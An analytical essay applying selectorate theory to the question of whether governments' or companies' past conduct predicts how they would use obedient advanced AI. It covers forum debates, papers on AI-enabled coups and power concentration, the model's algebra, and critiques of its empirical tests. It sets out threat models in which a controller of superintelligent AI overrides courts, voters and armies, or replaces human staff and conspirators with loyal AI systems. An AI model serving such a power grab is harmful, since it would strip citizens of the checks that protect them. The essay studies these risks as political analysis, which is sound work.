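# Selectorate theory and whether a ruler's past conduct predicts its conduct with advanced AI

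## The argument and the words it uses

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of why rulers behave as they do. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in full in 2003. According to the theory, rulers want above all to stay in power, so they look after the supporters they cannot do without. A president who needs millions of votes builds roads and pays for schools, while a general who needs forty officers buys them houses. The theory explains this difference without assuming that either ruler is a better person.

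Suppose AI becomes able to do most of the work that now needs people, including the work of governments and armies, and reliably does what its operators intend. The theory bears on which government, company or person would use such AI well if it were the only one directing it. The candidates have so far needed other people, and such AI might end that need. Their past conduct, which is how people usually judge them, may therefore be a poor guide to how they would use it.

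### Answers from the record

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (April 2025), Tomás B. raised a version of the question on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, USG for the US government, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, granted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve a great power's national interest, and asked whether anyone had justified the common assumption that American AGI would be better than Chinese AGI.

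Some of the 87 comments discussed whose laboratories were more likely to build an AI that obeys anyone at all. Those comments no longer apply once obedience is assumed, and in much of the rest of the thread, people argued from each country's record. Jackson Wagner cited China's repression of Hong Kong, Tibet and above all Xinjiang, and in America's favor, the rule of law and elections that can change the government every four years. Erich Grunewald listed the American voters, courts, free press and nonprofits that might stop someone from using an early AGI to concentrate power. Another commenter credited the United States with mostly leaving other countries alone even when nuclear weapons gave it extreme military dominance. People who leaned the other way also argued from records. One cited fifty years in which American productivity gains went to the very rich while wages stagnated. Others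 cited the killing of Native Americans, the wiretapping of allied leaders and Guantánamo Bay.

The argument mixes two kinds of evidence. Xinjiang is evidence of what a government does to people who can hardly hurt it, while courts and voters are evidence of what other people can prevent a government from doing. A commenter called sanyer objected that they might not be able to keep preventing it, because whoever controlled a superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including its checks and balances. A second commenter, mako yass, found this implausible because such a plot would need a whole team of researchers willing to do something plainly evil and illegal in secret, while trusting one another not to defect. Sanyer answered that the researchers could themselves be AIs. Mako yass's safeguard depends on people refusing to take part, so it works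 only as long as the plotter needs people.

A similar exchange followed an essay by Michael Dickens (2026), *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Dickens argued that whoever controls it can defeat any opposition, so liberal democracy would continue only if the controller allowed it. He imagined the head of an ASI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, deciding to seize power. If the president sent the army, the ASI could defeat it, and if Congress ordered DARPA to give up the system, DARPA could refuse.

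One reader replied that a takeover is not in DARPA's culture and that the agency would probably hand control to the government voluntarily. The reader added that democracy has already lived with a very powerful weapon, and that "Oppenheimer also didn't take over." When Dickens explained that DARPA was only a stand-in, the reader extended the point to companies, giving the example of Anthropic, an AI developer. It had launched its Glasswing project to get software vulnerabilities fixed, when it might have kept them secret for its own takeover attempt.

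J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but he could not have used them to become a dictator. The army held the weapons, he had no soldiers or bomber crews, and a bomb cannot collect taxes or guard a prison. He may have had no wish to be a dictator, but the example is poor evidence of that because he never had the option. The reader's better point was that officials would see an AI project nearing such power and step in first. That is a reason to doubt that anyone would stop depending on other people, whether or not they had good character.

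### The argument against relying on records

The case against answering from records has four steps.

1. A ruler's conduct tracks its dependence on supporters.
2. AI could remove much of that dependence.
3. Rulers made their existing records while they depended on others.
4. So those records may not predict how the same rulers would behave without that dependence.

The argument uses several of these words more narrowly than usual, and the example of a restaurant can show what each one means.

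A *ruler* is the person or small group that makes the decisions in a state, a company or any other organisation. The restaurant's ruler is its owner. A country is not a ruler, though people often confuse the two. One commenter in the 2025 thread warned against treating countries as single points because the people within them differ so much. Another noted that an American-built AGI might answer to the administration of the day, to the Constitution or to the leadership of Google. The record of the United States is the work of many rulers, at most one of whom would be in charge of the AI.

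The *controller* is the ruler who directs *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can do most of the work that now needs people, including government and military work. If the restaurant's bookings, orders and payments all run through one account, and only the owner's brother has the password, the brother is in the controller's position even though he doesn't own the restaurant.

*Dependence* is the degree to which a ruler loses power or income if other people withdraw their support or their work. The term covers people whose work the ruler needs, as well as the supporters who keep the ruler in office. For example, a restaurant owner with only one cook depends heavily on that cook, even though the cook has no say in who owns the restaurant.

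A ruler's *aims* are what it would do if it needed nobody's support. For a restaurant owner, they would include what the owner would pay the cook if the kitchen ran just as well without one. Nobody can observe this directly while the owner still needs a cook. A *track record* is past conduct used to predict later conduct, such as the ten years of loan repayments a bank checks before lending to the owner again.

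*Aligned AI* is AI that reliably does what its operators intend. A taxi driver who takes the restaurant's owner where the owner wants to go is aligned in this sense, even if the owner plans to burn down a competitor's restaurant there. Many writers use "aligned" to mean good for humanity, which is a much stronger requirement. Dickens considers an ASI that would refuse any order to violate civil liberties. Such an AI would itself be a check on the controller, and the argument here concerns controllers who have no such check.

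### Who argued what, and where the weak points are

No single author proposed all four steps of the argument. The link between conduct and dependence is the core of selectorate theory. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim of the same kind, that modern states serve citizens as a by-product of needing them. They interpret even universal schooling and mass political participation as responses to that need. They mean dependence in the wide sense, which includes needing the cook as well as the voter. If law, habit or conviction explains most of rulers' conduct instead, the argument fails at its first step. The sections "How selectorate theory explains what rulers do", "Tests of the theory across countries and in the laboratory" and "What else may explain how rulers behave" cover that dispute.

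Others have also argued that AI could remove rulers' dependence on human supporters. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator's supporters can abandon or overthrow the dictator, and lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the claim to established democracies. It argues that leaders could replace military and government staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, and would then need no human supporters for a coup. The essay *Extreme power concentration* also assumes that AI will obey its operators, and puts the automation of labour first among the causes of such concentration.

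A coup may not even be necessary. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, expects that law, elections and the threat of strikes could formally remain but stop having much effect once an elite can carry out the largest projects without human workers. "Whom AI could make unnecessary to a ruler, and whom it could not" discusses how much of a ruler's dependence on other people would disappear.

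No ruler has ever governed alone, so the claim that rulers made their records while they depended on other people looks like the safest step in the argument. In *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, a follow-up to his essay, Dickens makes the related point that coups and permanent dictatorships were already possible twenty years ago, and that present conditions hold them in check. But rulers have depended on others to different degrees. Governments have ruled colonies and prisoners whose goodwill they hardly needed, and some rulers have gained money that freed them from depending on their taxpayers. These cases are the parts of the record most like a ruler's situation with advanced AI. "Rulers and officials whose dependence changed" and "How democracies have treated people they do not depend on" cover them, and "What a company's record shows about its leaders" covers the same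 issue on the smaller scale of companies.

In the 2025 thread, Thane Ruthenis made a version of the argument that a ruler's record becomes unreliable when its circumstances change. Ruthenis wrote that earlier US administrations might have kept acting in roughly democratic ways out of inertia, even with overwhelming AI power, though Ruthenis would not have bet on it. In Ruthenis's view, the 2025 administration was already pushing at the limits on its power and would seize the chance. Ruthenis therefore distrusts a record of good behaviour but relies on a record of straining against restraints. This is consistent, because bad behaviour despite pressure reveals something about a ruler's aims, while good behaviour may just be a response to the pressure. "What a ruler who needs no one would do" and "What past conduct can reveal about a ruler's aims" discuss this further.

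### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who accept the argument variously conclude that the record predicts nothing, that it predicts less, or that conduct will get worse. An invented numerical example helps to separate these conclusions.

Suppose a town has 100 landlords and many empty flats. Tenants can easily move out if a boiler breaks, and 95 of the landlords repair boilers within a week. Then flats become scarce, tenants cannot easily leave, and only 60 landlords, all from the original 95, still make repairs that quickly. Average conduct has got worse, and a landlord's record has lost most of its value as a predictor. A landlord with a clean record now has a 63% chance (60 in 95) of repairing a boiler within a week, compared with 60% for a landlord picked at random. The record is still of some use because the five landlords who neglected boilers when tenants could leave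 still neglect them. If all 100 had made prompt repairs when flats were plentiful, their records would not help predict which of them would continue to do so.

Either conclusion can also be true without the other. Suppose the landlords had been skimping because empty flats left them short of money, and higher rents now let them pay for repairs. Their old records would then be a poor guide, though their conduct would improve. Or suppose every landlord became a little slower with repairs and the order from best to worst stayed the same. Conduct would get worse, but the record would still be an excellent guide to choosing a landlord.

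Hardly anyone defends the view that a ruler's record predicts nothing. It would require every ruler, whatever its aims, to behave identically under dependence. Mitchell Porter came closest in the 2025 thread by suggesting that the differences among human political systems shrink almost to nothing next to a superintelligence, so it is hard to infer from a political system what its AI would be like. But Porter also thought that culture and individual psychology might matter more, and people leave records of those too. Dickens expects a de facto global dictatorship whether a democracy or a totalitarian state gets there first, which is a claim about who would hold power. A record may still bear on how that dictator would treat everyone else.

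*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an example of the view that the record predicts less. Its author does not dispute that China treats ethnic and religious minorities badly, but argues that this and other common reasons for disliking the party are less decisive over the long term than they seem. The author judges by welfare, and concedes that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will find such a future considerably worse.

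The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts with little hedging that governments will become far less responsive to citizens once they no longer need citizens' support. Its comparison with oil states overreaches by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho is more careful, treating an AGI that concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to study.

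Either way, the prediction also assumes that many rulers treat people decently only because they must, which is not among the four steps. Without that premise, a ruler's conduct could improve once he depends less on others. For example, a dictator who robs the public to pay off his generals might stop once he no longer needs generals.

Which conclusion matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between Washington and Beijing, or between two companies, only needs to know which would behave better. If every candidate would get worse by about the same amount, the ranking based on their records still holds. If records predict less, the choice becomes closer to a guess, even if no candidate gets worse. Someone deciding whether any single actor should direct advanced AI also needs to know how well the best candidate would behave, since even that candidate could be bad.

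One can also argue from the record while taking the objection seriously. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend liberal societies, meaning market economies under democratic government, as the best means of navigating the far future. They think pessimists underestimate the institutional dynamics that carried such societies past earlier predictions of crisis. But they ask whether the standard arguments for markets and for democracy survive transformative AI, rather than simply extending the trend. Any ruler's record can be tested the same way, by finding out what produced the good conduct and whether AI would leave it in place.

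## How selectorate theory explains what rulers do

The argument against relying on a ruler's record starts from the claim that rulers act according to how much they depend on supporters. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow turned a version of that claim into a mathematical model. In the model, how a ruler spends public money depends largely on how many supporters the ruler needs and how many people could replace them.

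### Whom a ruler needs

Selectorate theory assumes that rulers want to stay in office. This doesn't imply that they are selfish, because a politician has to hold power to achieve anything else in politics, as Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) point out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The model also assumes that no ruler can govern alone, and that supporters will leave for a rival who offers them a better deal.

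In *The Dictator's Handbook*, their version of the theory for general readers, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) argue that even absolute monarchs fit this description. When Louis XIV took control of the French government in 1661, the state was nearly bankrupt, and the old aristocrats and army officers whose loyalty he needed had reason to look for someone who could pay them better. Louis opened the officer corps and the bureaucracy to newcomers, including some commoners, and made the old nobles spend much of their time at Versailles, where their income depended on his favour. He still needed officers and officials, but he could now choose them from a much larger pool, so anyone who held a post knew the king could easily replace them.

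The theory describes a country as nested groups: the residents, the selectorate, the winning coalition and the ruler. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the four political scientists' book on the theory, defines the selectorate as the people with the qualities required to help choose the government and to receive the private benefits it hands out. The required quality is rank in a military junta, noble birth in an old monarchy and adult citizenship in a democracy. Each member of the selectorate has some chance of joining the winning coalition, though the chance can be tiny. The winning coalition is a part of the selectorate just large enough for its support to give the ruler power over everyone else.

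To keep the mathematics manageable, the 2002 version assumes that all members of the selectorate have the same tastes and count equally towards a winning coalition, so a general with a tank division counts for no more than a captain with a desk job. It also assumes that coalition members receive equal payments.

### What loyalty costs

Suppose a rival asks a colonel in the ruler's coalition to change sides. The rival can offer the colonel a great deal of money today, but cannot credibly promise to keep paying. In the original model, every member of the selectorate has a personal or ideological affinity with each candidate. Members know their affinity with the present ruler, but learn their affinity with a new one only after the change. The new ruler then keeps the W people with the strongest affinity, where W is the size of the coalition, and drops the rest, including some who made the takeover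 possible. Since the colonel can't tell in advance who will be kept, the chance of a lasting place is W/S, where S is the size of the selectorate.

This ratio is the theory's *loyalty norm*. The name is confusing because a low ratio means strong loyalty. If only one person in a thousand gets a place under the next ruler, the current ruler's supporters have good reason to stay loyal.

Lecture slides from the University of Chicago, *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), set out a simplified version that takes only a little algebra. Let R be the government's revenue. If a challenger promises to divide all of it among a new coalition, each member will receive R/W. A defector has a W/S chance of being a member, and so expects

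(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The ruler has to pay each current supporter at least R/S. Paying W supporters that minimum costs W × R/S and leaves the ruler with R(1 − W/S).

In a hypothetical country with revenue of $1 billion a year and a selectorate of a million people, a defector expects $1,000. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters pays $1 million for their loyalty and keeps 99.9% of the revenue, while a ruler who needs 500,000 pays $500 million and keeps half.

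The first ruler is so rich because the 1,000 supporters needed are easy to replace as well as few. Suppose a junta also needs 1,000 supporters, but only 2,000 officers are eligible. An officer who defects has an even chance of a place in the next coalition, and so expects $500,000 from defecting. The junta's ruler must match that for each of the 1,000 supporters, which takes $500 million and again leaves the ruler only half.

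In the simplified version, with a selectorate of a million, each essential supporter gets $1,000 whether there are 1,000 or 500,000 of them. That looks wrong, because real dictators pay their generals much better. The simplified version gives this result because it has a single contest, in which defectors don't know whether they will be paid at all. In the original, the contest repeats, and the challenger can give the whole treasury to the people who bring about the takeover before dropping any of them. The ruler has to match that windfall as well as the uncertain payments that would follow it.

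If one leaves out public goods and values every dollar equally, the condition in the 2002 paper reduces to

ruler's spending = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S),

where d is what a supporter would accept today in place of a dollar next year. The table compares the two versions for d = 0.9.

| Selectorate | Coalition | Each supporter gets (simplified) | Ruler keeps (simplified) | Each supporter gets (original) | Ruler keeps (original) |
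|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% | about $100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $1,000 | 50% | about $364 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 | 50% | about $182,000 | 82% |

In both versions, the ruler keeps more as W/S falls, and the junta's ruler keeps the same share as the ruler with half a million supporters. The versions differ a good deal on how much the ruler keeps, and in the original that amount depends heavily on how patient supporters are. At d = 0.5, the ruler with 1,000 supporters in a selectorate of a million has to spend about half the revenue. A ruler can spend less on patient supporters because the steady income they would risk by defecting matters more to them than the windfall. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

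The model also leaves open what the ruler does with the money it keeps. In the Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a talk at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader might spend it on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or put it in a Swiss bank account. The ruler's aims determine how this discretionary revenue is used, whereas competition determines the payments to supporters, whoever is in office. "What a ruler who needs no one would do" considers the case in which nearly all revenue is discretionary.

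### Why large coalitions get public goods

So far the ruler has paid supporters in cash, but it can also give them things that benefit everyone else. Suppose a sewer system would cost $20 million and be worth $100 to each resident. A ruler with 1,000 supporters could give each of them the same benefit with $100,000 in cash. A ruler with 500,000 supporters would need $50 million. The two options cost the same at 200,000 supporters ($20 million divided by $100), and above that number the sewers are cheaper.

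At least a million people live in this country, so the sewers are worth at least $100 million in total, five times their cost. The ruler with 1,000 supporters still has no political reason to build them, because nearly all the benefit would go to people whose support the ruler doesn't need. The ruler with 500,000 supporters builds them to save money, and 500,000 or more other residents get sewers as a by-product.

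The junta with 2,000 eligible officers doesn't build the sewers either, even though it spends half its revenue on keeping power. The ratio W/S affects how much a ruler must spend, but the size of W determines whether public goods are a sensible way to spend the money. People outside the coalition may therefore get nothing from a ruler who spends heavily to please 1,000 officers.

A challenger's incentives differ from a ruler's. In the Chicago version, a challenger offers to build the sewers whenever the selectorate exceeds 200,000, however small the coalition, because a defector who fails to get a place in the new coalition would still have the sewers. Once established, though, the new ruler would have the old ruler's reasons not to build any more. An opposition movement's promises of public works may therefore be sincere but still a poor guide to how it would govern.

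Few real policies are purely public or purely private. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues borrow an example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments there set up boards that bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered farmers cheap loans, fertiliser and irrigation. Letting the price rise would have helped every farmer, whereas subsidies let officials choose which farmers to help.

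### What the theory predicts

Under selectorate theory, rulers with larger coalitions should spend more in total and put a larger share into public goods, such as health, education and the rule of law. They should also set lower taxes. A ruler who needs only a few supporters can tax heavily and use the revenue to compensate them. This is harder when supporters make up a large part of the population, because they pay much of the tax.

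Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict worse corruption where coalitions are small, for several reasons. Rooting out corruption would be a public good, which a ruler with a small coalition has little incentive to provide. Letting supporters take bribes is also a convenient way to pay them, especially in a country that has trouble collecting taxes. The ruler also has more left over to steal after paying supporters.

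Selectorate theory predicts that rulers with small coalitions and large selectorates should last longest. This does not follow strictly from the model, in which no ruler loses office because each knows the best offer a rival could make and matches it. The 2002 paper adds the hypothesis that leftover money helps in a crisis, when a ruler may suddenly have to pay supporters more. Autocrats should be most at risk early on, while their supporters are still unsure of their places. The paper reports that autocrats last about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, and that autocrats who survive the first few years often stay until old age or illness.

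A ruler can therefore lose power by adopting good policy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) explain in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* that when a ruler with a small coalition spends money on the public, a rival can offer that money to the coalition instead. The pattern would appear even if few rulers calculated in this way, since those who spent too much on outsiders would tend to lose power. This also makes a ruler's record harder to interpret, because if generous autocrats tend to fall, the ones who leave long records will look much alike, whatever they would have liked to do.

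The model's predictions above hold while W is no more than about half of S. Beyond that, requiring more supporters may not improve government. Suppose a challenger needs 80 members of a 100-member selectorate to take over. The ruler can prevent this by keeping the support of 21 members, so it needs to please only those 21. Raising the requirement to 90 would reduce that number to 11. Requiring broader agreement to remove a ruler can therefore shrink the group the ruler depends on.

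Rulers, their supporters and everyone else also want different institutions. A ruler prefers a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in a dictatorship where everybody can vote but the elections are rigged. People outside the coalition want it to be large, because public goods are all they get. Members of the coalition lose from its growth at first, because the private rewards are divided among more people. Past a certain size, they gain from further growth, because each has a better chance of a place under the next ruler and the current one has to spend more to keep them. A king and a small court can therefore agree to keep the court small, while a larger court may start pressing for reform.

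*The Dictator's Handbook* turns these results into five rules for staying in power. In the wording quoted in *Selectorate Theory*, a post on LessWrong, they come to roughly this:

1. Keep the winning coalition small.
2. Keep the selectorate large, so that you can replace anyone who dissents.
3. Control the flow of revenue.
4. Pay supporters enough to stop them overthrowing you, but so little that they still depend on you.
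5. Don't take supporters' money and give it to the masses.

Following the first two rules lowers W/S, and the fourth rule describes the ruler's payment in the formulas. The last rule applies to rulers with small coalitions, because a ruler who needs half the voters can reward supporters by improving the lives of the masses.

Following the first rule is dangerous for a ruler because it means removing coalition members, who may resist. Each member would gain from a purge that removed others, but a member who isn't sure of surviving has more to lose than to gain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, conclude that a ruler must carry out a purge before the victims can react. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in July 1979 and called a meeting of the country's leading officials six days later. He announced a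 plot, probably invented, and named 68 people in the room one at a time. Guards escorted them out, and the officials who remained cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the 68. By the same reasoning, officers who expected a ruler to replace them with AI would have a motive to act first, if they still could.

A ruler's spending may change even if W and S do not. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, extends the model to cover time in office. Supporters who have survived several reshuffles can be more confident of keeping their places, so the ruler can keep their loyalty with smaller rewards. The extended model predicts that both autocrats and democrats provide fewer public goods the longer they stay, though coalition size has a larger effect than time in office. If so, good conduct in a ruler's first ten years is weaker evidence about the next ten than it appears,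 even if neither the ruler's character nor the constitution has changed.

### When people outside the coalition can revolt

In the original model, residents outside the selectorate have no way to hurt the ruler. The 2008 paper adds the option of joining a revolution, which brings a new system of government if it succeeds. Those who join lose something by taking part, whether or not it succeeds.

Public goods please people, which makes revolt less attractive, and make workers more productive, which brings in more tax. But some, such as a free press and the freedom to hold meetings, also help people organise against the government. In the model, a revolution is therefore more likely to succeed as the supply of public goods grows.

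Rulers with mid-sized coalitions face the greatest danger of revolution. When the coalition is very small, the government provides so little that many residents want a revolution but can't organise one. A ruler with a very large coalition provides enough to keep most people reasonably content. When the coalition is mid-sized, people have the means to organise and still have something to gain. In one numerical example in the paper, this middle range runs from 39 to 662 coalition members.

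A ruler in that range can give people more of what they want or take away what helps them organise. In the same example, the ruler prefers to take things away when it has fewer than about 494 supporters, and to give when it has more. Cutting public goods also helps the ruler by making private rewards a larger share of what supporters get, so they have more to lose by defecting and cost less to keep.

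Banning meetings and newspapers also costs a government money, and how much depends on where its revenue comes from. A government that relies on taxes needs people to work, trade and share information. Suppose a ban cuts the output of ordinary businesses by a tenth. A government that raises all of its $1,000 million a year from taxing those businesses loses $100 million a year. One that gets $900 million from oil and only $100 million from those taxes loses $10 million, so it can afford the ban much more easily.

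Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term *free resources* for oil revenue, foreign aid and other income that the government can collect without much work by its citizens. Such income makes revolution more tempting, because citizens can see how much they would gain if a government with a large coalition spent it. In countries with small coalitions, free resources therefore increase the threat of revolution and make repression the more attractive response. Their paper reports cross-country data that broadly fit this account.

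The extension brings the theory closer to dependence in the wide sense. A ruler doesn't need the political support of taxpayers outside the coalition, but loses money if they stop producing. This gives them some protection, much of which they lose when the ruler has oil revenue. Revenue from an economy that ran almost entirely on AI would be free in the same sense as oil revenue, if the government could collect it without human workers.

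### What counts as a winning coalition

Everyday political words come close to the idea of a winning coalition, and each differs from it in a way that affects the predictions.

People usually take *democracy* to include independent courts, a free press and legal limits on leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave these out of the definition of W, and argue that many of them result from a large coalition. A country can also hold free elections while its leaders depend on fewer people than the number of voters suggests. In many Indian constituencies, they write, a local patron could deliver a whole bloc of votes, so politicians had to satisfy the patrons more than the voters.

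*The Dictator's Handbook* opens with Bell, a poor town near Los Angeles. Bell held elections, but its leaders needed very few supporters to win them. The town had about 36,600 residents and 9,400 registered voters, and 473 votes would have been enough to win a council seat in 2009. Four of the five council members were receiving close to $100,000 a year, when comparable towns paid an average of $4,800, and the city manager earned $787,000, nearly twice the US president's salary.

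People belong to a winning coalition because the ruler needs their support, whether or not they belong to an *elite*, a group with unusual wealth, status or influence. The nobles whom Louis XIV kept at Versailles remained an elite even as he came to rely on others. In a large democracy, most coalition members are ordinary voters who don't belong to an elite.

W is the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, which can be much smaller than the number the ruler has (*popular support*). Bill Clinton won the 1992 US presidential election with about 43% of the vote against 38% for George Bush. Setting aside the electoral college, he needed only slightly more than 38% to win. A dictator whom nine in ten citizens admire still has a small coalition if 200 officers could remove him and his admirers could not stop them.

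The definition is harder to apply to a parliament with first-past-the-post elections, where the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its seat. In a parliament with two parties and 100 districts of 1,000 voters each, a party needs 51 seats to govern and 501 votes to win each seat, or 25,551 votes out of 100,000. This is why *The Dictator's Handbook* puts the coalition of a British prime minister at a little over a quarter of voters. If three parties ran evenly matched candidates, 334 votes could win a seat, and 17% of voters would be enough.

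But members of parliament can also remove a prime minister. Conservative members forced out Margaret Thatcher in 1990 without a general election. If the governing party has 51 members in parliament and a majority of them can replace its leader, the selectorate is 51 and the coalition is 26, which looks more like a junta than a democracy. The theory would then predict that a prime minister stays in power by giving out ministerial posts. Prime ministers do give out posts, but members of parliament also want to keep their seats, and for that they need policies their voters like. The basic model leaves out supporters who have supporters of their own. It works well enough here if one treats the voters as the coalition, but the definition fits both groups, so one has to know how Britain works to choose between them.

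A one-party state raises the same difficulty, with less information to resolve it. *The Dictator's Handbook* separates the *nominal selectorate*, everyone with a legal say, from the *real selectorate*, the people who actually choose. It identifies China's real selectorate as the voting members of the Communist Party. In their 2001 article, however, the four political scientists put nearly every adult citizen of the Soviet Union in the selectorate, because almost anyone had a slight chance of rising to prominence. The Chicago slides give the central committee as an example of a party state's winning coalition.

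The choice greatly changes some predictions but doesn't affect others. China's Communist Party has about 100 million members, and its central committee has about 200 full members. With S = 100 million and W = 200, the ruler keeps practically all of the revenue under the simplified formula. If only the central committee could choose the ruler, and a bare majority of 101 were enough, the ruler would keep about half. In both cases the ruler needs the support of no more than 200 people, so the theory predicts few public goods. That prediction is easier to test than the one about the ruler's share.

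Even the figure of 200 is based on the party's formal structure, but a general secretary might in practice depend on a dozen colleagues and a few army commanders. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on applying the theory to autocracies, questions how useful the two concepts are where formal rules for replacing a ruler do not exist or have little effect. In such a country, a researcher may have to infer the coalition's size from the ruler's behaviour, and then cannot use the same behaviour to test the theory.

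## Tests of the theory across countries and in the laboratory

Nobody has counted the essential supporters of every government, so Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues tested the theory using estimates of W and S drawn from existing ratings of political institutions. They checked whether governments with higher scores treated people better.

### How to score a country

Most of the ratings come from Polity, a dataset on how countries choose their rulers and how freely people compete for power. Under the rules quoted by Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, a country gets one point for each of these conditions:

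1. The government is not military.
2. The chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
3. People outside a hereditary line can reach the top office.
4. The country has a competitive party system.

W is the number of points divided by four. S depends only on the legislature. It is 0 if the country has no legislature, 0.5 if its members are appointed and 1 if they are elected.

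Present-day China scores two points out of four, so W = 0.5. It earns one point because its government is civilian and another because its top office is not hereditary. It earns none for the other two conditions, because its leader faces no opponent and there is no competition between parties. Its National People's Congress is elected, though indirectly, so S = 1.

The scores put political systems in a rough order, but they don't measure the share of people whose support a ruler needs. China scores 0.5, but if the central committee is the coalition and the party's members are the selectorate, the true ratio is about two in a million. Britain scores 1, although its prime minister may need only a little over a quarter of voters. Every full democracy gets the maximum, so the scores can't distinguish one democracy from another.

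Some scores are impossible under the theory's definitions. A civilian monarchy with no legislature has W = 0.25 and S = 0, so its coalition is larger than the selectorate that contains it. Bormann and colleagues found that W exceeded S in 1,513 of the 12,459 cases in the original data. The loyalty norm, W/S, is also undefined when S = 0. The formula was adjusted to avoid this, but no theoretical reason was given. The adjusted ratio is almost the same variable as W, with a correlation of 0.99, so these data cannot test the theory's separate predictions about W and W/S.

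### What the authors found in 2003

*The Logic of Political Survival* used regression to compare the scores with dozens of outcomes. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor among countries that are alike in certain other respects. The results looked strong. Countries with the highest W had life expectancies about 13.5 years longer than countries with the lowest, and illiteracy rates 20% to 40% lower. They also had less corruption and fought fewer wars.

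The authors illustrated the effect on growth with two imaginary societies, each starting with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, income per person was still $2,000 in the society with a small coalition but had risen to $23,627 in the one with a large coalition. They thought differences of this size might almost be enough to explain the gap between North and South Korea.

One objection is that W is just another measure of democracy. Three of its four points come from Polity, which also publishes a widely used democracy score, and the correlation between W and democracy is about 0.8. The authors anticipated this and reported that W still predicted good government after they controlled for democracy, usually better than democracy did. If that were right, they would have found the part of democracy that accounts for most of its effect on how well a country is governed.

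### Why the controls did not work

The paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the technique used in the book, called *residualization*, had not really controlled for democracy.

Suppose children with bigger shoes read better only because they are older. Each year of age adds ten points to a child's reading score, and each extra shoe size goes with one more year of age on average. Comparing children of the same age tests whether shoes matter. Their scores won't vary with shoe size, so the estimated effect of shoes will be zero.

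Residualization replaces age as the control with the error left over after predicting each child's age from shoe size. A nine-year-old with the feet of a typical eight-year-old counts as +1. By construction, these errors are uncorrelated with shoe size, so they cannot account for any of the difference between children with big and small shoes. The regression estimate is therefore ten points per shoe size, the same as it would be without age data.

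The algebra is short. Suppose an outcome y depends on coalition size W and democracy D:

y = a + bW + cD + error.

Democracy can be split into a part that W predicts and a leftover part v, so that D = g + hW + v. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (a + cg) + (b + ch)W + cv + error.

A regression on W and v therefore estimates the effect of W as b + ch, when the real effect is b. The extra term ch is the part of democracy's effect that the regression wrongly attributes to W, and leaving democracy out would produce the same error. The regression also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Clarke and Stone point out that the technique would have been harmless in reverse, removing from W whatever democracy predicts. Similarly, one can remove from shoe size whatever age predicts, and then ask whether children with unusually big feet for their age read better.

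The book also residualized income, which sometimes affected the results more than residualizing democracy did. In the savings regression, residualizing democracy lowered the estimate for W by 7.8, while residualizing income raised it by 23.0. Correcting both errors changed the estimate from +12.6 to −2.6. Correcting only the democracy error would have made the theory look even better. In the government spending regression, both errors favoured the theory.

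The authors argued in their defence, in private correspondence with Clarke and Stone, that democracy is itself a result of W. Clarke and Stone replied that ordinary regression handles this unless unmeasured causes affect both democracy and the outcome, in which case residualization doesn't help either.

A related defence is stronger. If large coalitions create a free press and make countries richer, and these lengthen lives, then comparing only countries with equal democracy and income hides part of what large coalitions achieve, and the corrected figures could be too low. But anyone who argues this is counting the effects of democracy and income as effects of W, and cannot also claim that W outperforms democracy in a fair comparison. The data do not establish whether large coalitions came before democracy and higher incomes.

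### What survived the correction

Clarke and Stone replaced the residuals with the actual values for democracy, income and the other residualized controls, and reran the regressions. The table gives the estimated difference between countries with the lowest and highest W. Some of the figures come from a longer 2006 draft of their article, *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*.

| Outcome | 2003 estimate | Corrected estimate |
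|---|---|---|
| Government spending (% of GDP) | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Political rights (seven-point scale) | +5.9 | +1.2 |
| Illiteracy (percentage points) | −36.4 | −12.6 |
| Life expectancy (years) | +13.5 | +2.7 |
| Annual economic growth (percentage points) | +1.7 | −0.5, not significant |
| Corruption score (higher means less corrupt) | +4.9 | +0.7, not significant |

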